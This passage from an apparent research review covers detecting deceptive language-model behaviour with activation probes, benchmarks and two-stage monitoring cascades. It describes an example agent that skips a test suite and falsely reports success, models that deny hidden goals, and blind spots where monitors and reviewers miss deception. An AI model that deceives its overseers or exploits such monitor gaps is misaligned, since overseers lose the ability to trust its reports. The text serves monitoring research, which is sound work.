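The researchers also looked for attention heads that contribute to the deceptive sentence. They used the Bluff environment to choose a small set of heads, at most 8.3% of a model's total, and replaced their activations with ones from an honest continuation. In the other four environments, this reduced the average per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77%.

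The juncture and the lie occur at different places in the transcript. In Bluff, the juncture is a sentence in the reasoning, while the lie is the later announcement of the cards. The juncture needn't sound deceptive. In the payment program, it might be an honest remark that the full test suite takes an hour, if most continuations from that point skip the tests and claim success. A detector that marked this remark would have found the best place to intervene, but its overlap with the 40-token report would be zero. Researchers therefore need to state whether a localisation test targets the juncture or the lie.

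Resampling is much too slow for live monitoring. Merrill and Srivastava's experiments ran for about six weeks on roughly 24 graphics cards. Testing 15 positions in one 10,000-token agent run, with 50 continuations of 5,000 tokens at each position, would require generating 3.75 million tokens and repeating every tool call. Resampling is better suited to building test data or investigating a few serious alarms.

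### Data for testing localisation

*TRACE*, a 2026 benchmark of reasoning-model safety by Wu, Chen and colleagues (not the conversation rating scale of the same name), includes annotations of the evidence for each safety label. Four open models answered 1,993 prompts, and 5,000 of the resulting sets of prompt, reasoning and answer were usable. Three larger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote and quoted the text that justified their labels. A quotation was kept only if it came from a model in the majority and appeared word for word in the source. People annotated the cases in which no quotation qualified.

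Guardrail models were far better at labelling text as safe or unsafe than at identifying the evidence for those labels. The best of 18, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 score of 84.26% for judging reasoning traces, but its explanations for those judgements had a token F1 of only 14.88% against the quoted evidence. In one example, another guardrail correctly labelled the prompt, reasoning and answer unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe content.

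The gap probably exaggerates how badly these models locate harm. They wrote explanations in their own words, so an accurate paraphrase could score poorly. The metric also ignores word positions, so the right words from the wrong sentence still raise the score.

A probe test could avoid both problems. The models that wrote the traces are open, so a researcher could recompute their activations, find each quotation's position and calculate the token-level AUROC within each trace. Recall would be more reliable than precision. The annotators only had to justify a label, so they may have left some harmful sentences unmarked, and a probe that correctly flagged one of these would be scored as producing a false positive.

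*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) labels the whole trace instead. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into chunks and assigns each chunk one of six labels, such as recognising the user's intent or producing directly harmful content. Human annotators agreed with these labels 89.43% of the time. Across 19 models answering harmful questions, the average share of reasoning tokens labelled "directly harmful" ranged from 1.85% to 41.25%. Those averages include traces with no harmful content, so the average share in traces that do contain it is higher. Data like this can test whether a probe finds the edges of a long harmful passage, but would be of little use for testing whether it finds a 40-token lie in 10,000 tokens.

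### How many alarms are real

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad transcripts with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

so a reviewer would go through about 112 alarms for each real case. In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of real alarms is

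πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

On a test set where half the transcripts are bad, 98.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real, and few test sets in this field are large enough to measure a rate that low. If a transcript's score is the maximum over its tokens, the false-positive rate may also rise as transcripts get longer.

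### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The usual solution is to add a second stage after the probe. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and raises an alarm for those above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, whose decision is final.

When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make its best point look slightly better than it is.

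A combination can reportedly beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer prompts.

This design doesn't check the probe's highest-scoring alarms. If a confession or an alarming keyword pushes a transcript's score above the upper threshold, the transcript never goes to Flash. In Anthropic's system, the larger classifier checks everything the probe flags, so it can overturn those alarms too. Neither design catches a bad transcript the probe scored as clearly harmless.

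In the base-rate example, suppose a second model reviews all 10,089 alarms, confirming 90% of the real ones and clearing 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are real. If the model clears only 90% of the false alarms, 7.5% of the remaining alarms are real. The 7.5% figure may be closer to the truth, because text that causes a false alarm in the probe can also mislead a language model. The calculation depends on the second model's error rate on transcripts the probe has already flagged, which may be much worse than its error rate on ordinary traffic.

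### Showing the reviewer only the passage

If each transcript has 10,000 tokens, those alarms cover about 100 million tokens. Reading only a 500-token passage from each would reduce this to 5 million. It could also make the reviewer more accurate, since some language models overlook misbehaviour in long transcripts. But only two of the seven monitors in *The Oversight Gap* got worse on long runs. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 percentage points, and results on short runs didn't predict which monitors would fail. So operators have to test their reviewer before assuming that shorter passages make it more accurate.

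For a pasted request for malware, the passage is often enough. For the payment program it is nearly useless, because the report's wording doesn't reveal the lie, so the reviewer could only guess. In one condition of *The Oversight Gap*, nothing in the visible transcript could distinguish good behaviour from bad, and the monitors' accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Cutting a transcript down to the wrong passage can likewise remove the evidence needed to tell them apart.

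In Merrill and Srivastava's second study with crowdworkers, each snippet of reasoning either stopped just before the commitment juncture or included that sentence. By majority vote, workers judged 26.1% of the shorter snippets deceptive and the rest unclear. Adding that one sentence raised the share judged deceptive to 78.7%. All the traces ended in deception, so the study doesn't measure how often people would wrongly accuse an honest model based on a snippet.

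A better package for the payment program would contain the flagged report, the user's request and a list of every command the agent ran. The list is short, and it would show that the agent never ran the test suite. The text around the report could show that only if it went back to the beginning of the run.

A reviewer cannot confirm some true alarms by reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the example of two models that deny having a particular hidden goal in the same words, only one of which is lying. A reviewer who reads both transcripts in full cannot tell which model is lying and would probably clear both. If the operator lets that verdict overrule the probe, the second stage will discard the kind of deception for which reading activations has the clearest advantage over reading text. To check such alarms, the operator needs other evidence, such as the model's training history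 or its behaviour when it has no reason to hide the goal.
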